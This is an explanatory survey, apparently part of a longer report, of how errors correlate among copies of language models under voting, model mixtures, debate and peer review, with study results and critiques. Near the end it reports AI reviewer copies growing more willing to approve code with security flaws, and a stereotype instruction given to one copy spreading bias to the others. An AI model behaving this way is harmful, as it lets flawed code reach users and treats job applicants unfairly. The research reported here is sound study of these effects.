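A ρ of 0.906 describes how errors vary over a particular set of questions. It doesn't mean that copies influence each other, since they made their estimates separately. With only one question, A and ρ would both be 0, even if every copy gave the same wrong answer. The same model can have a very different ρ on a different mix of questions, as gpt-oss-20b did on the containers, where its ρ was 0.19.

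A low ρ is not always good. In one arm of the study, the models listed the factors of an estimate and a calculator multiplied them. This cut ρ from 0.56 to 0.19, but the teams' error rose by about half a power of ten because the products varied wildly. Noise makes copies look more diverse without making them more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a change with reducing shared error only if it lowers A and improves the team's answer.

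We can't tell the cause of a shared error from the correlation either. The models may have learned the same mistaken fact, the question may be badly worded, or the answer key may be wrong. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possible mistakes, and leaving those questions out changed the average error very little.

Two features of the experiment probably made the copies' answers more alike than they would be in normal use. The models ran with their reasoning modes switched off and had at most 1,024 tokens for an answer. The prompts also required each answer to begin with the final number, so each copy gave its estimate before writing down any calculation. Copies that worked through the factors first might give more varied estimates and gain more from averaging, but they might also agree more often on the same wrong factor.

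### Reasoning models and larger models

Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning directly. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights, so any difference between the two modes must come from the reasoning. Two sizes of the model answered each question eight times in each mode, on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For each question that got at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

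C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times wrong answer a occurred. If the five wrong answers to a question are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, then C = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. On the mathematics set MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. C also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make using only questions on which both modes had made at least two mistakes. This suggests that the increase did not occur only because reasoning solved the questions with varied wrong answers and left those that tend to produce the same wrong answer.

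Across eight open-weight models, a vote among eight copies removed about a quarter of the errors that one copy made on MATH-500, whether or not the models reasoned. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often, but it also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct from 37% to 14%.

Tests on the leading commercial models are less detailed. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave several leading models of 2025 and two small ones 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each model answered every question five times.

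| Model | First answer | Vote of five | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 9% |

The last column is calculated from Ku's counts and accounts for the questions that voting turned from right to wrong. The large models gained fewer points because they had fewer errors left to correct. Ku concludes that the large models' errors are deterministic, with all five copies typically choosing the same wrong answer. That can't be right for GPT-5 in this run, because voting corrected 18 of its roughly 28 mistakes and introduced none.

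Ku's other results make the size of the gain uncertain. In three runs with different prompts, single answers from GPT-5 scored 98.6% to 98.8% on the same questions. The vote gained at most 0.4 points over those runs, and the first of the five answers may have been an unlucky sample. Claude's gain almost disappears in the same comparison, while the small models still gain around five points.

Voting sometimes lowers even a large model's score. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about things that a video implies but doesn't show. One call scored 78.5, while a vote of three scored 77.4. Two or three of the runs often misread the scene in the same way, for example by counting one person twice because she appeared in two shots. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini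 got most of their improvement from the first five samples, and increasing the number to 20 added little at four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.5 became less accurate, which the paper attributes to voting "breaking 23% of easy problems". Voting replaces a correct answer with a wrong one only when a wrong answer is more common among the samples, so at least some of those problems can't have been easy for the model.

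None of these studies measured ρ for a current frontier model over a wide range of questions. An operator can get a more useful figure by running a set of questions with known answers, about 20 times each, and counting how often the most common answer is wrong. That count estimates the errors that would remain in a very large vote.

### When all the copies agree

A unanimous vote is strong evidence when the voters are independent, but copies of one model can share errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement indicates correctness, using 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science class had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by sampling each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed for 77% of the entries in the data, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those entries.

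The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers matched each other less often, but its majority answers were slightly more accurate, at 52% correct against the larger model's 48%. Higher agreement among a larger model's answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this.

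Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options rather than from the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the share of correct majority answers fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. Both models tended to avoid option D regardless of its content, so copies that see the options in the same order tend to avoid the same answer.

The class wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and the answer key may be wrong on a few questions. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's answers again matched one another more often than the smaller model's but were no more accurate. In another check, also on 48 questions, high-agreement answers from Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong 36% of the time. That check used only ten answers per question, so the true rate could be quite different.

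Agreement can still save money. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed needed 60% fewer samples for the same accuracy. Agreement is also a weak sign that an answer is right, since answers with more agreement were right more often for every model and question set in the main study. An operator could reasonably use it to decide which answers people should check first, but half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would also need checking.

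Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers that looked more certain, in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote. Bahuguna found that neither agreement among the answers nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which questions voting would help with.

A judge with outside information can do better than a vote, because it doesn't rely on how often an answer occurs. Ku trained a small model on official explanations of LSAT answers and used it to grade the reasoning behind five attempts by another copy of the same base model. On 77 new questions, the grader chose the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 56% for a vote. Nine of its correct choices had lost the vote, and these generally came from only one or two of the five copies.

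### A claim of 3.4 failures in a million

*The Six Sigma Agent* applies voting to business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. Its name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job into small steps, has five models or copies carry out each step, and accepts the most common result. If they disagree too much, it adds more, up to 13. Patel and colleagues claim that the system meets the standard using cheap models that each get 5% of steps wrong, a 14,700-fold reduction in the error rate. They also claim that a vote among 11 can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99.

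Their own formula contradicts the claim about correlation. In its proof, all the copies succeed or fail as one with probability ρ, and they act independently otherwise. If p is the error rate of a single copy and F is the failure rate of a vote among independent copies, then

failure rate = ρp + (1 − ρ)F

The first term doesn't depend on the number of copies. At ρ = 0.99 and p = 5%, it is 49,500 failures per million, almost as many as one copy would produce. Even if F were 0, reaching 3.4 per million would require ρ below 0.000068.

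The figure of 0.99 appears to come from an algebra error. With T as the target failure rate, solving the formula for ρ gives (T − F)/(p − F), but the paper has (p − T)/(p − F), which is 1 minus the correct value. The paper's example of 11 copies also misses the target even with no correlation, because F is 5.8 per million. With 13 copies, F is about 1 per million, and ρ would have to stay below about 0.00005 to meet the target.

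Patel and colleagues report much higher correlations from their own system: 0.42 at first, 0.18 with a temperature of 0.7, and about 0.08 with models from different companies. Putting 0.08 into the formula gives 4,000 failures per million. That would be a useful improvement, about 12 times fewer failures than with a single copy, but still more than a thousand times the target rate.

The 4,000 isn't a reliable forecast either. Real copies don't switch between total dependence and total independence, and the theorem's formula is only an upper limit on failures. The failure rate of a large vote depends on how many steps most of the copies get wrong. If there is one such step in 10,000, the vote will fail about 100 times per million steps, however many copies take part. Adding copies when a vote is close doesn't catch these failures, because copies that strongly share an error agree with each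 other and the vote isn't close. The paper assumes that errors are diverse and acknowledges that voting can't correct systematic ones.

According to an appendix, Patel and colleagues calculated the published defect rates from the formula for independent errors and did not count failures. The rates therefore don't test whether errors are independent. (For 13 copies, the formula gives about 1 per million, but the paper has 3.4.) To show by counting, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, they would have to check about 880,000 steps against known answers and find no failures.

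## Whether varied copies or mixed models err differently

A vote among copies fails on questions that most of them get wrong, so a better vote needs copies or models that make mistakes on different questions. Variety also makes it more likely that at least one attempt will work when a verifier checks the results, and less likely that copies splitting a job without a plan will choose the same part.

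The easiest way to vary copies is to raise the temperature. Rewording the prompt or assigning personas takes a little more effort, and giving each copy its own information or tools takes more still. Using models from other developers usually takes the most work, apart from training the weights further.

### Temperature, wording and personas

Temperature affects only the random draws. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and the model gives the wrong one a score of 2 and the right one a score of 1. A copy answers correctly 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 38% at temperature 2. The figure stays below 50% at any temperature, so a vote among many copies picks the wrong answer. A higher temperature does help when a reliable verifier checks repeated attempts, since the chance that at least one of four is right rises from 71% at temperature 1 to 85% at temperature 2. When a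 copy reasons at length before answering, temperature also affects which lines of reasoning it follows, so the most common final answer can change. In the Fermi experiment, a higher temperature spread the estimates out but hardly improved their average.

Rewording the prompt can remove errors that come from its wording. For example, GPT-4.1 tends to avoid option D in multiple-choice questions, so if each copy saw the options in a different order, the copies would tend to avoid different answers. Errors in what the model knows are harder to remove this way. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They used three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional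 solution. Two programs written from different prompts failed the same tests almost as often as two written from the same prompt.

A persona is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested personas with three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven sets of reasoning and general-knowledge questions. When all the agents in a team ran the same model, personas made little difference. The best average score from voting was 66.0% with personas and 65.5% without.

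### Different information and tools

Copies that read different documents have different evidence, which changing their temperature or persona cannot give them. Suppose five copies each look up a fact in a different source, and each source is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of the copies is then right 94% of the time. If all five read the same source, or five sources that repeat one press release, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

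Tools can have a similar effect. Carlini's new test for the compiler led each copy to different bugs. This helped the copies divide the work, but it doesn't show how much different tools would improve a vote. Yang and colleagues count tool access as a kind of diversity, but they varied only the models and personas in their main experiments. For a factual question, giving the copies different sources is probably still the first thing to try, because the sources can correct a false belief that all the copies share.

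### Two varied agents and sixteen copies

Yang and colleagues' main claim is that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. In the supporting comparison, a vote of sixteen plain copies of one model scored 65.3%, while a vote of two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7%. The scores were almost the same when agents exchanged messages before answering.

The 65.3% is an average over three separate runs, one for each model, so the comparison doesn't show that two varied agents beat sixteen copies of the best model. The paper's results for one question set, Formal Logic, allow a check. Sixteen agents with mixed models and personas got 54.0% there, and sixteen copies of Llama with personas got 54.8%. Mixing models therefore added nothing to the best single model on that set. (Personas did help on Formal Logic, where they raised Llama's score by 12 points.)

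A vote of two is also an odd test of diversity, because neither agent can outvote the other. When they disagree, something has to break the tie. If the tie is broken at random, the vote is right whenever both agents are right and half the time when only one is, so its expected accuracy is the average of the two agents' accuracies, however their errors are related. Unless the tie-break used some information about the answer, the two varied agents did well because their individual answers were good, not because their errors cancelled.

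The results from larger teams are better evidence. When each agent had a different model and persona, the best score for a vote was 76.9%. Mixed models without personas reached 71.5%, so personas added about five points to a mixed team, although they had added almost nothing to a team with one model. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues explain the gains with what they call effective channels, which are independent sources of information about the answer. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel. If each new channel supplies any missing piece of evidence with probability α, K channels leave on average at most a fraction (1 − α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty. At α = 30%, the bound is 70% for one channel, 24% for four and 6% for eight. The formula assumes that channels are independent, so we can't use it to determine whether two personas or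 two models provide two channels.

To estimate the number of channels, the researchers convert each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the lists are. Their estimate, K\*, is 1 when all the outputs mean the same and equals the number of agents when they have nothing in common. For two outputs with similarity s,

K\* = 2ᴴ, where H = −λ₁ log₂ λ₁ − λ₂ log₂ λ₂ and λ₁, λ₂ = (1 ± s)/2.

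At s = 0.9, K\* is 1.22. An operator could use this measure on real work because it needs no answer key, but it reflects differences in what the agents write, not directly in their errors. Voting results on ARC, a set of school science questions, show why this distinction matters.

| Team | K\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copies of one model | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
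| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised K\* three times as much as mixing models did, but they added 0.2 points of accuracy, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. Copies of one model prompted to act as a careful logician and an expert mathematician may make the same mistake and explain it in different words.

The researchers also ran two OpenAI models on Formal Logic. For GPT-4.1 mini, varying the prompts raised the score of a two-agent vote from 47% to 56%, and of a sixteen-agent vote from 48% to 52%. For GPT-5 mini, it raised the score of a sixteen-agent vote from 6% to 49%, but this is weak evidence for diversity. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the 6% probably means that the plain prompt produced answers the grader couldn't use.

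### When copies of the best model beat a mixture

Mixing models has an obvious cost, which is that most of them are worse than the best one. Suppose the best available model is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and a manager adds two weaker models and takes a majority vote of the three. If each weaker model is right with probability q and all the errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

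0.8 × (2q − q²) + 0.2 × q²

At q = 75%, the vote scores 86%. At q = 65%, it scores 79%, slightly worse than the best model alone. The break-even value is exactly two thirds, so the vote does worse than the best model if the others score 14 points lower than it, even if all the models' errors are completely independent.

Shared errors make the condition stricter. Suppose the weaker models are again right 75% of the time, but all three models get the same 15% of questions wrong and err independently on the rest. The vote then scores 83%, which removes more than half of the original gain.

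Experiments with written answers show the same trade-off between quality and diversity. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a request and another model combine their answers into one. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a reference answer.

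In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the different models with repeated samples from the best one, a method they call Self-MoA. Six answers from WizardLM-2, combined by the same model as before, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of six models. Alone, WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% and the other five models between 25% and 44%, so the mixture had much weaker answers to combine. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues had reported a score for their own mixture that almost matched Self-MoA's. A judge model may also favour answers from models similar to itself.

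Li and colleagues tested more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2, on questions with known answers. Higher average quality and greater diversity both improved the result, but quality mattered more on all three question sets. An increase of one standard deviation in quality added 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 for diversity.

Mixing models beat repeatedly sampling one model only narrowly, and under special conditions. Li and colleagues combined questions on general knowledge, code and mathematics, and used three models that were each best at one of these. Six samples from the best all-round model averaged 59.7%, and the best of 13 mixtures averaged 60.0%. Taking six samples from the best model for each question's subject averaged 62.7%, but this required knowing the subject. With two models about equally good at general knowledge,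 a half-and-half mixture scored 70.7%, while six samples of one model scored 69.0% and six of the other scored 71.3%. In another arrangement, which combined samples a few at a time, adding an equally good second model to 30 samples of the first raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5.

These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues because the baselines differ. A mixture can easily do better than the average of its members and still do worse than repeated samples of the best one. The mixture of five models in the Fermi experiment also did no better than copies of its best member. A company that knows which model is best for a task should start with copies of that model, and add a different model only if it is nearly as good and gets different questions wrong.

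### How alike different models are

Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, often with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applications. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

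Part of this agreement comes from the questions themselves. A good exam question has at least one tempting wrong answer, which people who have never met will also choose. A few answer keys are also wrong, so two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. These faulty keys should affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real mistakes, and may explain some of the extra correlation among them.

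How often models' errors agree also depends on the task. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that they agreed less often than expected by chance when the models could decline to choose between applicants. When the models had to choose, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of copies, three models with that average correlation are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Leaving out the questions that the models had probably seen answered in training made almost no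 difference.

Some of this correlation comes from chance that no forecaster could have predicted. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, every perfectly informed forecaster says 50%, and all of them are off by 50 points in the same direction. But the models also shared a bias, since all three overestimated how often the events would happen. Human forecasters on the site that supplied the questions had about half the squared error of the best model, so better forecasts were possible, at least for people who could follow the news. The models were older and had only a short description of each event.

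An operator who has several equally good models must still choose between them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign that two models would make different mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together, as in a zip file. If two texts share many patterns, the combined file is barely larger than one of them compressed alone. They corrected this measure for how often each character occurred, so that it reflected the order of the characters.

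On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose texts shared fewer patterns chose the same wrong answers less often. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 in the group with the least similar. Differences in meaning didn't predict agreement (0.141 and 0.139 for the corresponding groups). The relationship with shared patterns was weak for individual pairs (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for ability and meaning), so the measure is better for shortlisting models than for making the final choice.

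### Programs written independently

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. The case for this method, like Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that errors are independent.

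In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without talking to each other, and ran every version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Although the programmers had different teachers, they worked from the same specification and had trouble with the same geometry.

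In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models, in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the initial tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

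Most of the failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle that contains them has the longest side as its diameter, but many programs calculated the larger circle that passes through all three points.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million, while three programs voting together failed 131 times on average. Much of that improvement comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Two good programs can easily outvote a bad one, but voting can't correct the mistake about circles when two of the three programs make it. Ron and colleagues also point out that 27 of the programs never failed.

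In their July 2026 study, Nogueira and colleagues found that voting raised average reliability from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The gain was 0.43 of what independent failures would have produced with three programs, and 0.44 with five. Five programs that failed independently would therefore have reached about 0.95.

| How the programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share, five programs |
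|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different types of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, whose reliability was 0.98. This agrees with the Self-MoA result.

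In this study, stronger models were less alike in which inputs they failed on, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the opposite for multiple-choice questions. The tasks may explain the difference. Weaker models tend to make the same elementary programming mistakes, such as using an algorithm that is too slow for large inputs, and stronger ones avoid them. On a multiple-choice test, the questions a strong model gets wrong are often those with a particularly plausible wrong answer, which other strong models are likely to choose too.

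Programs can also fail in different ways for the same reason. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of these patterns came from the same shortcut. The programs used only totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the task depended on how the grid's contents were arranged.

### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no correct answer, and people may want variety for its own sake. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on open-ended questions from real users and concluded that the answers were strikingly alike, whether they came from one model asked repeatedly or from different models. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fell into two groups. It presented this sameness as a long-term threat to human creativity that companies would have to address by changing how they train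 models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They re-examined the metaphors with several methods and didn't find two groups. They also object to the baseline, which compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if different poets wrote them. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They found that using different prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

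Prompts can vary the metaphors a copy writes but have little effect on its programming errors. Many metaphors are acceptable, so asking for an unusual one changes which of them the copy gives. If a copy makes a programming error because it doesn't understand the geometry of circles, asking for an unusual program doesn't teach it that geometry.

### The Hong–Page theorem

The best-known argument that variety can matter more than ability is a theorem in the 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In their model, a solver starts from a proposed solution and either improves it or gets stuck. When one member of a group gets stuck, another continues from the same point, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution further.

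Suppose there are four designs for a bridge, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Xena can get from A or B to D, but can't improve C. Yusuf can get from C to D, but can't improve A or B. If each starting point is equally likely, Xena averages 3.75 points and Yusuf 2.75. Ten copies of Xena still average 3.75, since they all get stuck when they start at C. Xena and Yusuf together always reach D, so they average 4.

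The theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one type of solver, and that one type is best on average. If a very large pool of solvers is drawn at random from the available types, with repeats allowed, the top ten will all be copies of the single best type, so they get stuck wherever one of them does. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every type, and a group with every type always finds the best solution. In the bridge example, if both types are equally common, ten solvers drawn at random include both 99.8% of the time.

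In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that the types can together solve every problem and that the best type alone can't. The theorem also has little bearing on real groups of talented people, who aren't identical. Hong and Page had supported it with a computer simulation in which random teams beat teams of the best individuals. Thompson attributed this result to the known usefulness of randomness in search.

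The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the differences between members do explain the random teams' success in the simulation. Random selection is one way to get members who differ. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the problem. Hong and Page's simulation gave every possible solution a random value, so skill on one problem predicted little about skill on the next. When similar solutions had similar values, expertise carried over better, and teams of the best performers could beat random ones.

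Thompson's point about real people is weaker when the team consists of AI copies, because the theorem's "best" team is itself a team of copies. But the theorem's solvers always do the same thing from the same starting point, whereas a language model draws its words at random. If a copy of Xena had a 5% chance of improving C, at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. The theorem also assumes that every member can recognise a better solution, so it applies to work with a reliable verifier and not to voting.

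### Copying one gifted researcher

If a laboratory could make a hundred copies of its most gifted researcher, it would expect more from them than from the next hundred candidates on its hiring list, unless the copies' shared weaknesses cancelled the advantage.

The case for copying is that researchers usually work on different questions instead of voting on the same one. One copy designs an experiment, another proves a lemma and a third repairs the measuring equipment. If the original makes a serious mistake in one project out of ten, about ten of a hundred copies on different projects will make one, and the rest will do excellent work. A hundred unrelated researchers of the same ability would also make about ten serious mistakes. The copies' mistakes may be of the same kind, but only the expected number matters when the projects are separate.

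The case against identical copies is that they also share their judgement about which projects are worth doing. Suppose a field has twenty plausible approaches to a problem, only one of which will work, and the original researcher dismisses five of them. If the working approach is equally likely to be any of the twenty, the copies will miss it 25% of the time, and adding another thousand copies won't change that. A group whose members dismiss different approaches would probably try all twenty, even if each member worked more slowly. Colleagues with other views might also notice when a whole line of work rests on a mistake.

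Both arguments can be right about different parts of the work. Copies of the best researcher are a good choice once somebody has picked the right projects. Their shared blind spots do the most damage when the copies also pick the projects, so a few outsiders with the power to assign projects could remove much of the risk with little loss. With AI models, the outsiders could be people or other models, although different models give so many of the same wrong answers that they may also reject some of the same approaches.

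## When copies discuss or review each other's work

Copies can also look for mistakes in each other's work. In a discussion, several copies answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In a review, one copy produces something, such as a program, and another looks for faults in it.

### A debate, round by round

Researchers call the usual form of discussion multi-agent debate. Suppose five copies have to choose the best of four drugs for a patient. Each copy first answers alone and gives its reasons. In the next round, each copy gets the question again with all five earlier answers, and writes a new answer. All five write at the same time, so no copy sees another's new answer before finishing its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the copies vote.

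Because a debate ends in a vote, any improvement over a single copy may come from the vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by also counting the votes before the copies read each other's work. They used five copies of each of two small models and averaged the results over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
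|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Llama, debate scored higher than a single copy but lower than a plain vote. For Qwen, five rounds of debate scored lower than even a single copy. Letting each copy read only some of the answers, or having a central copy combine them, also produced lower averages than the plain vote. Debate beat the vote on some question sets. On common-sense questions, for example, Qwen scored 85.7% after two rounds of debate, compared with 83.0% for the vote.

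Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model that works like drawing marbles from an urn. Suppose a copy's urn holds six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the copy answers correctly 60% of the time. In a round of debate it reads five answers, its own and four others, and adds a marble for each. The other copies have identical urns, so on average three of the five answers are right. The urn then holds nine marbles for the right answer out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five answers are right, the copy's chance of answering correctly rises to 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 47%. This chance is a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall in any round, but its expected next value always equals its present value.

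In this example, a vote of five is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 67.5% after one round. Each copy is as accurate on average as before, but the copies have all added the same marbles, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes and the vote cancels fewer of them. The copies in the Fermi estimation experiment also came to agree without reducing their shared error.

The urn model gives every answer the same weight, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If copies could recognise a good argument, right answers would persuade more often than wrong ones, and accuracy would rise with each round. Choi and colleagues report that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat, so these small models probably couldn't do this reliably. Qwen's arithmetic results were worse than the urn model predicts. One copy scored 81% and a vote without debate scored 99%, but a vote after three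 rounds of debate scored 67%. If debate had only made the copies converge on the same answers, that vote should still have scored about 81% or more, so debating probably led some copies to abandon correct answers.

In another test, the researchers locked in a copy's answer as soon as it was right. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 83%, but the method requires knowing the right answers in advance. As a practical substitute, they had copies either keep an answer that matched the majority or sometimes switch to the majority's answer. Each rule raised the average to between 75% and 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

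### When the copies know different things

In these tests, all five copies worked from the same question, so none had a fact that the others lacked. Discussion is much more useful when the copies have read different material. Suppose three copies investigate why a website has slowed down. The first reads the server logs, finds that the slowdown began at 14:00, and concludes that heavy afternoon traffic caused it. The second reads the database records, finds a search that takes fifty times as long as usual, and concludes that a disk is faulty. The third reads the list of recent changes and finds that somebody deleted a database index at 13:55, but dismisses the change as harmless and concludes that the network is at fault.

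A vote counts only the copies' conclusions, not the facts behind them, so it would end in a three-way tie between wrong answers. Once the copies exchange those facts, any of them can work out that the deleted index slowed down the search. A lead agent could also put the three sets of findings into one context and draw the conclusion itself, without a long debate.

### How discussion makes copies agree

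Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams in which each reviewer gives a score along with its comments, reads a summary of everyone's comments, and scores again. Most teams consisted of copies of one open-weight model with different roles, and each discussion lasted five rounds. The researchers measured three things:

- Conformity: the variance of the reviewers' scores falls from one round to the next.
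- Polarization: the average score moves closer to one end of the scale.
- Inertia: the average score changes less in each round than in the round before.

Suppose three reviewers score a paper from 1 to 10. They give 4, 6 and 8 in the first round, 6, 7 and 8 in the second, and 7, 7 and 8 in the third. The variance falls from 2.7 to 0.7 and then 0.2, an example of conformity. The average rises from 6 to 7 and then 7.3. Its movement toward the top of the scale is polarization, and the smaller change in the last round is inertia.

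All three patterns appeared in the experiments. In most settings the variance fell by at least half. The average drifted towards an end of the scale by up to half a point, and its last change was less than about a fifth the size of its first. Colleagues who share good evidence also come to agree, grow more certain and settle on a conclusion, so these patterns are not faults in themselves. The researchers therefore also looked at what the teams agreed on.

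In the coding test, one copy wrote programs for 280 security-related tasks, and four others reviewed them for security, speed, correctness and readability. The review reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs the reviewers rated fit for use, some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds of review. One lets an attacker redirect visitors to another website, and another lets an attacker write false entries in a log. The writing copy put more of these flaws into its code, and the reviewers grew more willing to approve it. Several models had the same weaknesses.

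In the hiring test, four copies rated how well 8,000 résumés fitted the jobs. The résumés were versions of 200 originals with the apparent gender and ethnicity changed. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one of the four copies to favour stereotypes. The other copies' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instruction.

Teams of AI reviewers discussed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The gap between the average scores of different research areas widened as the discussion went on, and the same areas tended to do badly whichever model the reviewers used. The papers in some areas may have been better, so this doesn't prove the reviews were unfair.

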